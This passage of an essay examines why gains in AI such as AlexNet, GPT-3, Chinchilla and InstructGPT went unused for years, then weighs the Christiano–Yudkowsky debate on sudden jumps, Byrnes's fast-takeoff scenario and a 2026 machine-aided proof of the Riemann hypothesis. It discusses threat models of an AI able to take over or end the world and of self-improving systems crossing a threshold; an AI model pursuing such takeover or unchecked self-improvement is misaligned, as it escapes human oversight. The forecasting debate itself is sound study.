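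Some such formulas existed before 2012. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) traces the prediction of performance on larger datasets back to a 1993 paper by Corinna Cortes and others at Bell Labs. Her co-authors included Jackel and Vapnik, who made their bets about big networks two years later. Hestness and colleagues point out that Banko and Brill's results on confused words also seem to follow a power law. But nobody had published a curve for large networks on photographs. From 2010 a vision group could have made one, and used it to foresee AlexNet's success, by training on an eighth, a quarter and half of ImageNet. Each run would have taken at most half as long as the next larger one, so the three together would have taken less time than a run on the full dataset, which needed about three weeks on a 2009 graphics card.

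### When GPT-3 became possible

Most of what GPT-3 needed existed by the second half of 2017. The web had long supplied enough text, the transformer had been published, and Nvidia had begun selling the V100 cards assumed in the $4.6 million estimate of GPT-3's training cost. One thing still missing was good software for splitting such a large network over dozens of cards, much as Krizhevsky had split his over two. The split was necessary because 175 billion weights, at the usual two bytes each, take up 350 gigabytes, and the best card of 2018 held 32. Engineers published good methods for this in 2018 and 2019, but a rich company could have developed them sooner by assigning several engineers to the work.

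Google, Microsoft, Facebook and a few others could have afforded the training run in 2017. OpenAI was then a small non-profit and could afford it only after bringing in outside investors in 2019.

It is harder to say when a well-informed sceptic should have expected a large language model to be worth building. The Baidu measurements came out in December 2017, but they covered older designs and implied only slow gains. GPT-2 was much stronger evidence. It answered some questions and summarised some articles without being trained to, and its larger versions did better than its smaller ones. Counting from GPT-2, the gain went unused for 15 months, and OpenAI needed much of that time to build and train GPT-3. Counting from the Baidu paper, it went unused for two and a half years. Some people seem to have concluded early that large language models were worth building. Dario Amodei led a speech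 project at Baidu that had found similar curves by 2015, then moved to OpenAI and co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper.

Even after GPT-3 came out, it was unclear whether the payoff exceeded the cost. OpenAI sold access to the model, but competitors did not rush to buy similar groups the way they had in 2013. DeepMind announced a similar model, Gopher, 19 months after GPT-3, though it had trained Gopher earlier.

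### Two cheap improvements that came late

The better examples of unused gains in these years needed very little compute. One concerns how to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that, under the scaling laws of 2020, model size should grow as compute^0.73 and data as compute^0.27. A laboratory with ten times the compute would then make its network 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. Other laboratories also trained very large networks on relatively little text. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens.

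In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 smaller models and found that network and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. The earlier experiments went wrong partly because they did not match the schedule for shrinking the step size to the length of each run. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. It used slightly more compute than Gopher but answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on a broad multiple-choice exam, against about 60%. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it cost much less to run. For two years several laboratories had trusted the earlier scaling formula too far and spent millions of dollars on badly proportioned models, when a set of much smaller runs would have revealed the mistake.

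The other improvement led to ChatGPT. A plain language model continues a text, so it may answer a question with more questions. OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on answers people had written and on their rankings of the model's own answers, and called the result InstructGPT. The further training took under 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Paul Christiano and others had published the basic method in 2017. OpenAI applied it to summaries in 2020, to general instructions by early 2022 and to ChatGPT that November. OpenAI, the only company that already had the model, the method and the staff, could probably have released a chatbot of this kind a year or more earlier.

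### The two episodes side by side

| | Image networks before 2012 | Language models before GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | about 2 years for a university, up to 5 for a large company | about 1 to 2½ years |
| Affordable compute left unused | about 800 times the old trend, or 110 by the longer trend line | about 9,000 times in 2017, about 100 times in 2019 |
| Who could have tried | any good laboratory with an excellent GPU programmer | perhaps ten companies |
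| Cost of the decisive run | under $1,000 for the cards, perhaps $200,000 with a year's work | $4.6 million, plus a large team |
| Could people foresee the return? | only from contests on simpler images | the loss, increasingly from 2017, but not its usefulness |

The language row for unused compute compares the original transformer and GPT-2 with AlphaGo Zero, which represents the most a company would pay. It measures spending on language only. The image row compares AlexNet with the trend for all notable systems, so the two rows measure slightly different things. Both still show that researchers could have used far more computing power than they did.

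The delay was longer in vision than in language, even though an attempt in vision was cheap and hundreds of groups could have made it. Cost therefore can't have been the main cause of the delay in vision. The number of groups made little difference because none of them expected a neural network to work. In language, the whole field already used neural networks, so a researcher who wanted to try a larger one had to justify only the expense.

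The small number of actors mattered more for language. If ten companies each had a one in five chance of deciding to try in a given year, nobody would try in about one year in ten. With three companies, that would rise to about half of all years. The decision at OpenAI depended on a few people with unusual confidence in scale, among them Sutskever, who had also persuaded Krizhevsky to enter ImageNet. His part in both breakthroughs suggests that belief in scale was still rare in 2019, despite AlexNet.

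### GPT-4 on the graphics cards of 2012

How much computing power people leave unused depends on how much money one assumes they could have spent. Epoch AI used a simulator of large training runs to estimate the largest run possible with an unlimited budget on GTX 580s, the cards that trained AlexNet. It found that about 16 million cards could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. At $300 each, the cards would have cost about $5 billion.

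The simulator divides the work in three ways at once. It makes 1,024 copies of the network, and each copy trains on different text. It cuts each copy's layers into 32 consecutive stages, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line. It then spreads the tables of weights in each stage over 512 cards. Multiplying these together gives

1,024 × 32 × 512 ≈ 16.8 million cards

At their advertised peak speed, 16 million cards could do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, so the result allows for half of that capacity to go unused. Several inputs are guesses, including the delays when cards exchange data and the share of peak speed a card can sustain. The simulator also leaves out hardware failures, though with 16 million gaming cards, some would have broken down every few minutes.

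The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and would have cost about ten times as much on 2012 GPUs as on modern hardware. That ratio matches the upper compute figure. At the lower figure, 1.6 million of the old GPUs might have been enough, for about $500 million, compared with the roughly $400 million that Epoch AI estimates for the 20,000 or so chips in GPT-4's cluster.

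This is an extreme case of a hardware overhang, in which existing computers could run much better AI than anyone has yet built. But GPT-4 was not an easy gain left unused in 2012. The transformer was five years away, and a recurrent network of that size would have used the graphics cards inefficiently and learned less from the same compute. Nobody had the software to split a network over even a thousand cards, or a tested method for turning a language model into an assistant.

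The larger version was also impractical. It would have cost $5 billion, which was more than Nvidia's annual revenue and most of what Google spent on research and development in a year. The cards alone would have drawn about 4 gigawatts, the output of four large nuclear reactors. Google could have afforded a $500 million version, so for that one the question is whether anyone could have foreseen that it would work. The full run would have been about 200 million times as large as AlexNet's, a bigger jump than the whole range over which Kaplan and colleagues later measured their trends. A sponsor in 2012 had no such trends to rely on, and could reasonably expect to be left with only used gaming cards if the run failed.

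### Money and ideas in 2026

Jared Kaplan, who led the scaling-law work with Sam McCandlish, later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the imaginary run on 2012 gaming cards. The arithmetic behind most of these models would therefore have been physically possible in 2012, and most of what was missing was fourteen years of ideas and data.

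The figure covers both the first stage of training on raw text and later training, according to a forum discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there noted that it applies to "most" models, so the very largest may have used more. The figure also leaves out the experiments that led to each model, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

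Little money seems to go unused now. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That quarter's spending would have bought Epoch AI's 16 million cards twice over. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Hutcheson (2026) judges in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

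In 2020 a company could have paid $460 million for a training run that cost a hundred times as much as GPT-3. Multiplying Anthropic's current spending by a hundred would take about $4 trillion a year, which no company or government could pay. A company can no longer scale up all its computing a hundredfold just by spending more, though it may be able to do so for a single run. If a modern chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, well under 1% of Anthropic's yearly compute bill. A run a hundred times as large would cost $14 billion. Anthropic could perhaps pay for it, but would have to take the chips away from customers and experiments. That is expensive while demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). So the absence of such a run looks more like a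 deliberate choice than an oversight.

Unused ideas are harder to rule out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of model abilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index. Most of that gain must have come from later training. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, but laboratories could have invested in it sooner.

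The first stage has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on text from the company's own code. They found that the loss has fallen seven times as fast since about February 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a researcher at METR, the evaluation group that published the analysis, attributes much of the acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of compute. If that is right, large improvements in method remained to be found after several years of intense competition. But measured abilities have not accelerated as much as the loss figures, and OpenAI has not said which methods it used, some of which may have been available for years and some of which may have needed new hardware.

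Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why the two are hard to separate. Many improvements that do little in small training runs help a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture of experts (a network that uses only some of its parts for each token) saves about 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Researchers could recognise that gain only once someone had the larger machine, so the years before that don't count as neglect.

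The same pattern can also cause good ideas to be neglected. An idea that failed a small test in 2018 might work very well at today's scale, but nobody will find out unless someone tries it again. Large laboratories can afford to do this far more often than vision groups could in 2010, and each has a strong commercial reason to. But they tend to test the same kinds of idea on the same kind of network, as the ImageNet teams did. A very different approach that needs a few hundred million dollars before it works well could still go untried, because the people with that much compute already have a method that works.

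## What the episode says about efficient markets and sudden progress

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how often a neglected approach produces a sudden jump, and whether the most powerful AI systems could arrive that way. Both knew about AlexNet, which Christiano named as a big win by a group that was small relative to its field. The years before 2012 are a fair test of their claims because the costs and dates are now reasonably clear.

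### Why Christiano expects small steps

Christiano's argument runs in four steps:

1. Before anybody builds an extremely capable AI system, somebody will be able to build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse system would already be very valuable.
3. Investors want that value, so somebody pays for the worse system about as soon as it becomes possible.
4. Each system therefore follows closely after one that is nearly as good, and no single step is very large.

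Christiano reasons that if a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier $5 billion would have bought an AI capable of transforming the economy. Its owner would have made enormous profits during those six months, so somebody should already have built it. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which everybody would notice.

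The argument depends on two generalisations, which Christiano described as typically but not always true. Giant jumps are rare when many people work on a problem and make slow progress, and many people usually work on a problem when it is worth a lot of money.

Christiano accepted that large jumps happen where few people are trying, and his main example was computer Go. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year in Elo, a rating of playing strength in which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. By his figures, AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012, which is sixteen years of progress at that rate, made in five. After allowing for faster hardware and a generous rating method, he guessed that it was about ten years ahead of schedule.

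Christiano didn't find this very surprising, because one programmer could set the record in Go before a large company took an interest. He expected such jumps to shrink as fields grew. To illustrate neglect, he ranked several fields by how crowded they were. Computer vision in 2014 was still near the less crowded end, below language modelling in 2021, and he expected the most powerful AI to come from a field far more crowded than either. Vision was even less crowded in 2012, so his view allows for an exception like AlexNet.

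### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky granted that a slightly worse system usually exists, but thought it often makes no difference. People can always find a precursor in hindsight, but that precursor may not have been the system that persuaded a board of directors to spend $100 million.

Yudkowsky also denied that having most of the technology brings most of the benefit. A nuclear chain reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. At 0.999, a thousand neutrons die out within 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 they grow to about 22 million. He thought AI systems that improve themselves might cross a similar threshold, in which case a version just below it would be far less useful than one just above.

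He also objected that few of the people who were supposed to be competing were exploring new approaches. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide were working on machine translation, and that most were adapting existing techniques to another language or looking for a tiny change that would beat the record by 1.2%. A field could look busy while nobody explored it, so people could keep missing an opportunity indefinitely.

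A program called EfficientZero gave them a new case to argue about that autumn. It learned simple Atari video games from about two hours of play, and it built on DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to predict how a game will unfold and plans its moves accordingly. MuZero learned from its errors in predicting scores and good moves. EfficientZero also compared its internal prediction of the next situation with what appeared on the screen, which gave it far more to learn from at each step. An outside estimate was that MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to do as well. Beth Barnes, another participant, called the change super obvious, recalled people discussing it in about 2018, and wondered why DeepMind hadn't tried it.

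Yudkowsky at first thought this refuted Christiano's view. Christiano replied that very few people had been working on learning Atari games from so little play, and that this small field had already been improving by a factor of two to four each year. Yudkowsky then asked why the last step towards very powerful AI couldn't also come from a line of research that few people had worked on for two years. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected any line of research that led to that step to have already attracted far more investment than language models had in 2021.

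### Shulman's intermediate view

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, expected very fast progress once AI systems did much of the work of improving AI, but he didn't expect a single brilliant algorithm to cause it. With thousands or millions of people contributing, individual strokes of luck tend to average out. A huge leap in method is therefore unlikely, and it is even less likely to come just as AI begins to speed up its own development.

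He did accept that a technology sometimes improves unusually fast for a while, and gave AlexNet and the move of neural networks to GPUs as an example. A milestone is more likely to fall in such a period because the field makes more progress then, but most milestones still fall outside these periods.

The ImageNet contest allows a rough check. Between 2010 and 2017 the winning error fell from 28.2% to 2.25%, or about 26 percentage points in seven yearly steps, and 9.4 of those points came in 2012. For an error rate picked at random from that range, there was a 36% chance that AlexNet was the first winner to reach it, compared with 14% if every year had brought the same improvement. If progress is measured by proportional reductions in error, AlexNet's share was only 18%. So 2012 was a favourable year, but most milestones still fell in other years, as Shulman's view implies. ImageNet is a single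 contest, and these were the years when networks moved to GPUs, so a longer record would probably give AlexNet a smaller share.

### How the three views fare on the years before 2012

Slightly worse systems did come before AlexNet, and banks paid for one of them, LeCun's cheque reader. Christiano's argument fails at the next step, that value attracts investment, because nobody who profited from reading digits paid for an attempt to classify photographs.

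A scaled-down AlexNet is a direct test of whether easy gains lay unused. With a tenth of the original's computation, it would probably have won the first ImageNet contest, in 2010. Graphics cards were already fast enough to train such a network, but nobody entered one.

Christiano could answer that the prize was too small to attract many researchers, since the contest offered mainly prestige. Speech recognition supports him, because companies already ran speech services and speech groups changed methods first. But these are only two fields, and speech researchers also had their data ready years earlier, which could explain why they changed first.

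The prize is also hard to measure. A program that gets a quarter of photographs wrong has few buyers, while one that gets a twentieth wrong has many. Investors in 2010 saw small yearly improvements and had no reason to expect the better program soon, which is partly why recognising photographs looked like a poor business. The value of good image recognition hardly changed between 2009 and the auction of Hinton's company, but by then buyers had learned that it was within reach. If a low estimate of the prize keeps people away, the mistaken belief that no large improvement is near can both keep a field empty and make a large jump possible.

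Yudkowsky's account of translation fits the ImageNet teams well, but his claim that people can overlook an opportunity for any length of time is stronger than this case supports. The delay lasted at most about five years and ended quickly once a result was public. AI Impacts estimates that the jump equalled three to six years of earlier progress, which is less than Christiano's figure for Go. The jump did not resemble a chain reaction, since the network that won in 2012 still got one photograph in six wrong, and its successors took three more years to make fewer errors than a trained person.

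The two men also disagreed about which idea had mattered most. Yudkowsky chose the layer-by-layer pretraining of 2006. Christiano thought it was historically unimportant and credited a series of smaller improvements by different groups. These included ReLU and, after AlexNet, residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer. AlexNet did not use pretraining, so Christiano is right about the technique. But Yudkowsky argued that pretraining got many people asking how to train deep networks, and the speech groups' account supports him.

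### What counts as a crowded field

Christiano's exception for neglected fields makes his view hard to test unless someone can say in advance which fields are neglected. After a sudden advance, people can always define the winner's area so narrowly that nobody else was working in it.

| Who counts as trying | Number shortly before AlexNet won | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in computer vision | probably thousands of people | crowded |
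| Teams in the ImageNet contest | 11 in 2010, 4 in 2011, 6 in 2012 | thin |
| Groups training convolutional networks on graphics cards | a handful | nearly empty |
| Teams entering a large convolutional network in ImageNet | 1 | empty until Krizhevsky tried |

AlexNet is a serious counterexample to Christiano's view if the field is computer vision, but he would expect the result if the field is large convolutional networks, because there was no competition there.

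Yudkowsky raised the same problem with a hypothetical case. A hundred start-ups spend a total of $10 billion looking for better methods, and one that spent $100 million finds an idea that makes its computing ten times as efficient. The discovery looks cheap if one counts only the winner's spending and expensive if one counts everyone's. Christiano said he would count it as cheap and would compare the winner with the 99 others. By that standard AlexNet counts against him, because Krizhevsky's rivals had the same images and were trying to lower the same error rate.

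Ajeya Cotra, who was also in the discussion, suggested a different test. She understood Christiano to expect steady progress in whatever large numbers of people are trying to improve. The Wright brothers' first flight was a leap in powered flight, but it did not at first lower the cost of travelling a mile, the measure the transport industry cared about. This test is clearer than counting people, because one can list in advance the measures that an industry watches. ImageNet is a hard case for it because its error rate was such a measure, but only for a small number of teams.

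Christiano also put a number on his view, saying he would be surprised if a clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on computing, and more surprised with each passing year. The transformer had already exceeded that in 2017. According to figures he took from the original paper, it matched earlier translation systems with roughly a hundredth of the computing for English to German and a tenth for English to French. He suspected that the hundredfold figure was misleading but accepted that it counted against him. Translation is arguably a harder case for him than ImageNet, because Google already ran a public translation service and employed people to improve it.

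It would help to count the methods being tried as well as the people working on a problem. Late in 2011, an observer could have learned from the descriptions of that year's ImageNet entries that no team had used a deep network, and from other reports that such networks had just beaten every other method on traffic signs. An untried method with recent wins on a neighbouring problem is a warning sign that anybody can check for beforehand. It would have pointed to AlexNet about a year early, but also to some failures, such as Intel's analogue neural chip. How reliable the sign is depends on how many failures it also picks out, and these are harder to find because people write fewer histories of them.

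### An undiscovered method that runs on one graphics card

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, takes up the case for a sudden jump. He predicts that language models will never reach the general ability of humans, but that an undiscovered kind of AI that needs much less computing power will. He notes that humans invented farming, computers and rockets with one brain design, specified by a fairly small genome, and concludes that a fairly simple learning method has yet to be found.

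Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind could be trained from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing that language models used in 2022. If Chinchilla is the comparison, that comes to

5.9 × 10²³ ÷ 1,000 = 5.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

A modern chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would finish the computation in 17 days, and renting it at $2 an hour would cost about $800. About forty of the cards Krizhevsky used could have done the same computation in a year. If Byrnes is right, enough computing power has been affordable since at least 2012, and only the idea is missing.

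He also expects it to take at most thirty person-years of research and about two calendar years to get from the first version that does anything impressive to one that far exceeds human ability. Until then, he thinks the new method will look like a curiosity, because language models will be better at everything useful.

The obvious objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that somebody would have found such a method by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the potential profit is very large, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also argues that many clever people can fail to solve a hard problem even if its solution turns out to be simple.

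AlexNet gives Byrnes's argument only limited support. Other people had published nearly all of Krizhevsky's methods before he started work, so the episode shows that a field can fail to use what it already has. Byrnes's argument requires that the field has failed to discover something, which is quite possible, but AlexNet is not evidence that anything remains to be discovered.

In the most detailed reply, a commenter argued that long before anybody could train a superhuman system on one graphics card, somebody would get a less efficient version working on a large cluster, possibly in combination with a language model. Going from a method a thousand times less efficient than the brain to one that matches it would take time, and people would see it happening. The commenter added that a method with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. One could explain the core of today's language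 models in about thirty pages, yet they took many years of research.

Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain must consist of many separately useful parts. Byrnes answered that a partial copy of the brain would do nothing that language models can't, so outsiders would not be impressed until the work was nearly finished. A third person compared this to taking apart a modern steam engine and copying the pieces. Inventors improved the engine gradually, but the copy might not run until the last piece was in place.

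The history of neural networks partly supports each side. Weaker versions appeared more than twenty years before the successful ones. But they did worse than the standard methods on photographs, so vision researchers mostly ignored them, much as Byrnes expects people to ignore early versions of his method. The progress that followed took more work than he predicts. In 2013 and 2014 alone, there were 60 team entries in the ImageNet contest. If each entry took just one person-year, the total is already twice his upper limit, for a single skill. He would reply that a general learner needs no separate research for each skill, and the history of image recognition can't show whether that is true.

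### After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, as an example of an unclaimed prize. Solving it would have brought $1 million and lasting fame. He guessed that it was still unsolved because it was hard. He wrote that companies might have failed to solve it even if they had spent billions, and that the proof might still turn out to be short and elegant.

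On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the next day that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof has 17 million lines of code, probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

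The analogy partly holds. The problem resisted mathematicians for 167 years, so fame and money don't guarantee a quick solution. But this proof is a poor example of a simple idea that everybody had overlooked. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035*, a digest of news about AI in science, that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that one number theorist described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. A first proof is often far longer than it needs to be, and a shortened one appeared within five days, as Rubinstein (2026) notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A short proof may exist, but nobody has found one. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a working draft, had 265 pages and left thirteen steps unproved.

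The timing also weakens the analogy. No earlier group could have used the AI model that Alpöge worked with, and the proof came soon after such models became good enough to help with this kind of research. In that respect, the proof fits the efficient-market argument that people take gains soon after the last ingredient arrives. Companies had spent billions by then, though on AI in general rather than on this problem.

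The proof is a bigger problem for Byrnes's view that language models would remain research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. He doubted that they would find the new kind of AI by themselves. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so Claude did not produce the proof alone. But Torres also reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. If language models can do that, they may also be able to search for better learning methods, including the one Byrnes has in mind. He anticipated this possibility and said he wasn't sure it mattered, because his main concern is what happens after the discovery. It does affect how long such a method could stay hidden, because laboratories could have models try thousands of unpopular ideas that no researcher would risk a year on.

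Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed the same problem in 2021. Christiano put the chance at one in three that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world economy grew by 7% a year for a sustained period. Yudkowsky gave a 40% chance of a machine proof before AI ended the world if the end was about five years away, and 65% if it was further off. He thought little extra growth would come before the end, so the two forecasts are roughly comparable. The proof came while the economy was growing far more slowly than 7%. If a proof with this much human guidance counts, it is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's picture, favouring it by a factor of 1.2 to 2. Christiano had said such a proof would not surprise him much.

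### How fast a laboratory could scale a new method

Scott Alexander takes up the possibility that language models are the wrong method in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He argues that this would not delay very capable AI by much. To estimate how soon a replacement might come, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough was t years ago, the chance of another within s years is

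s ÷ (t + s)

The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three, since 3 ÷ (9 + 3) = 0.25. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the same rule gives an even chance of an advance of that size within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five.

The rule is crude because it uses only the time since the last advance, which depends on which advances one counts. Moving the start of deep learning from 2010 to 2012 makes little difference, but if one started from backpropagation's popular success in 1986, the wait for an even chance of another advance would lengthen to forty years. Alexander also thinks the growing number of researchers will bring the next advance sooner than the rule suggests.

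Alexander also argues that a new discovery could be scaled up faster than the transformer was. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and he attributes most of that time to scaling up, which laboratories have now done. Any laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. GPT-3 came three years after the first transformer and used nearly 14,000 times as much compute. A laboratory that already owns the chips could attempt a similar increase, from a $10,000 experiment to a run of about $140 million, as soon as its engineers had the software ready.

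This removes one cause of delay, but the main difficulty in vision was getting somebody to try. Alexander expects laboratories not to risk new methods while larger language models keep improving. If that improvement stalls, he thinks they will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, then continue from where language models stopped, at about the same rate. Vision groups in 2011 were in a similar position: their SVMs were still improving, so they had little reason to change methods.

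A better method can sit unused in a laboratory's files while the old one keeps improving and the stock of chips that could run either grows. If the new method makes better use of those chips, it might start well above the level where language models stopped. Alexander's reason for expecting little delay is therefore also a reason to expect a larger jump. The vision groups of 2013 had to buy graphics cards and learn to program them, and the improvement after AlexNet took three years. A laboratory that switched methods today could go through much of the same process in a few months, before its competitors had seen a result to copy.
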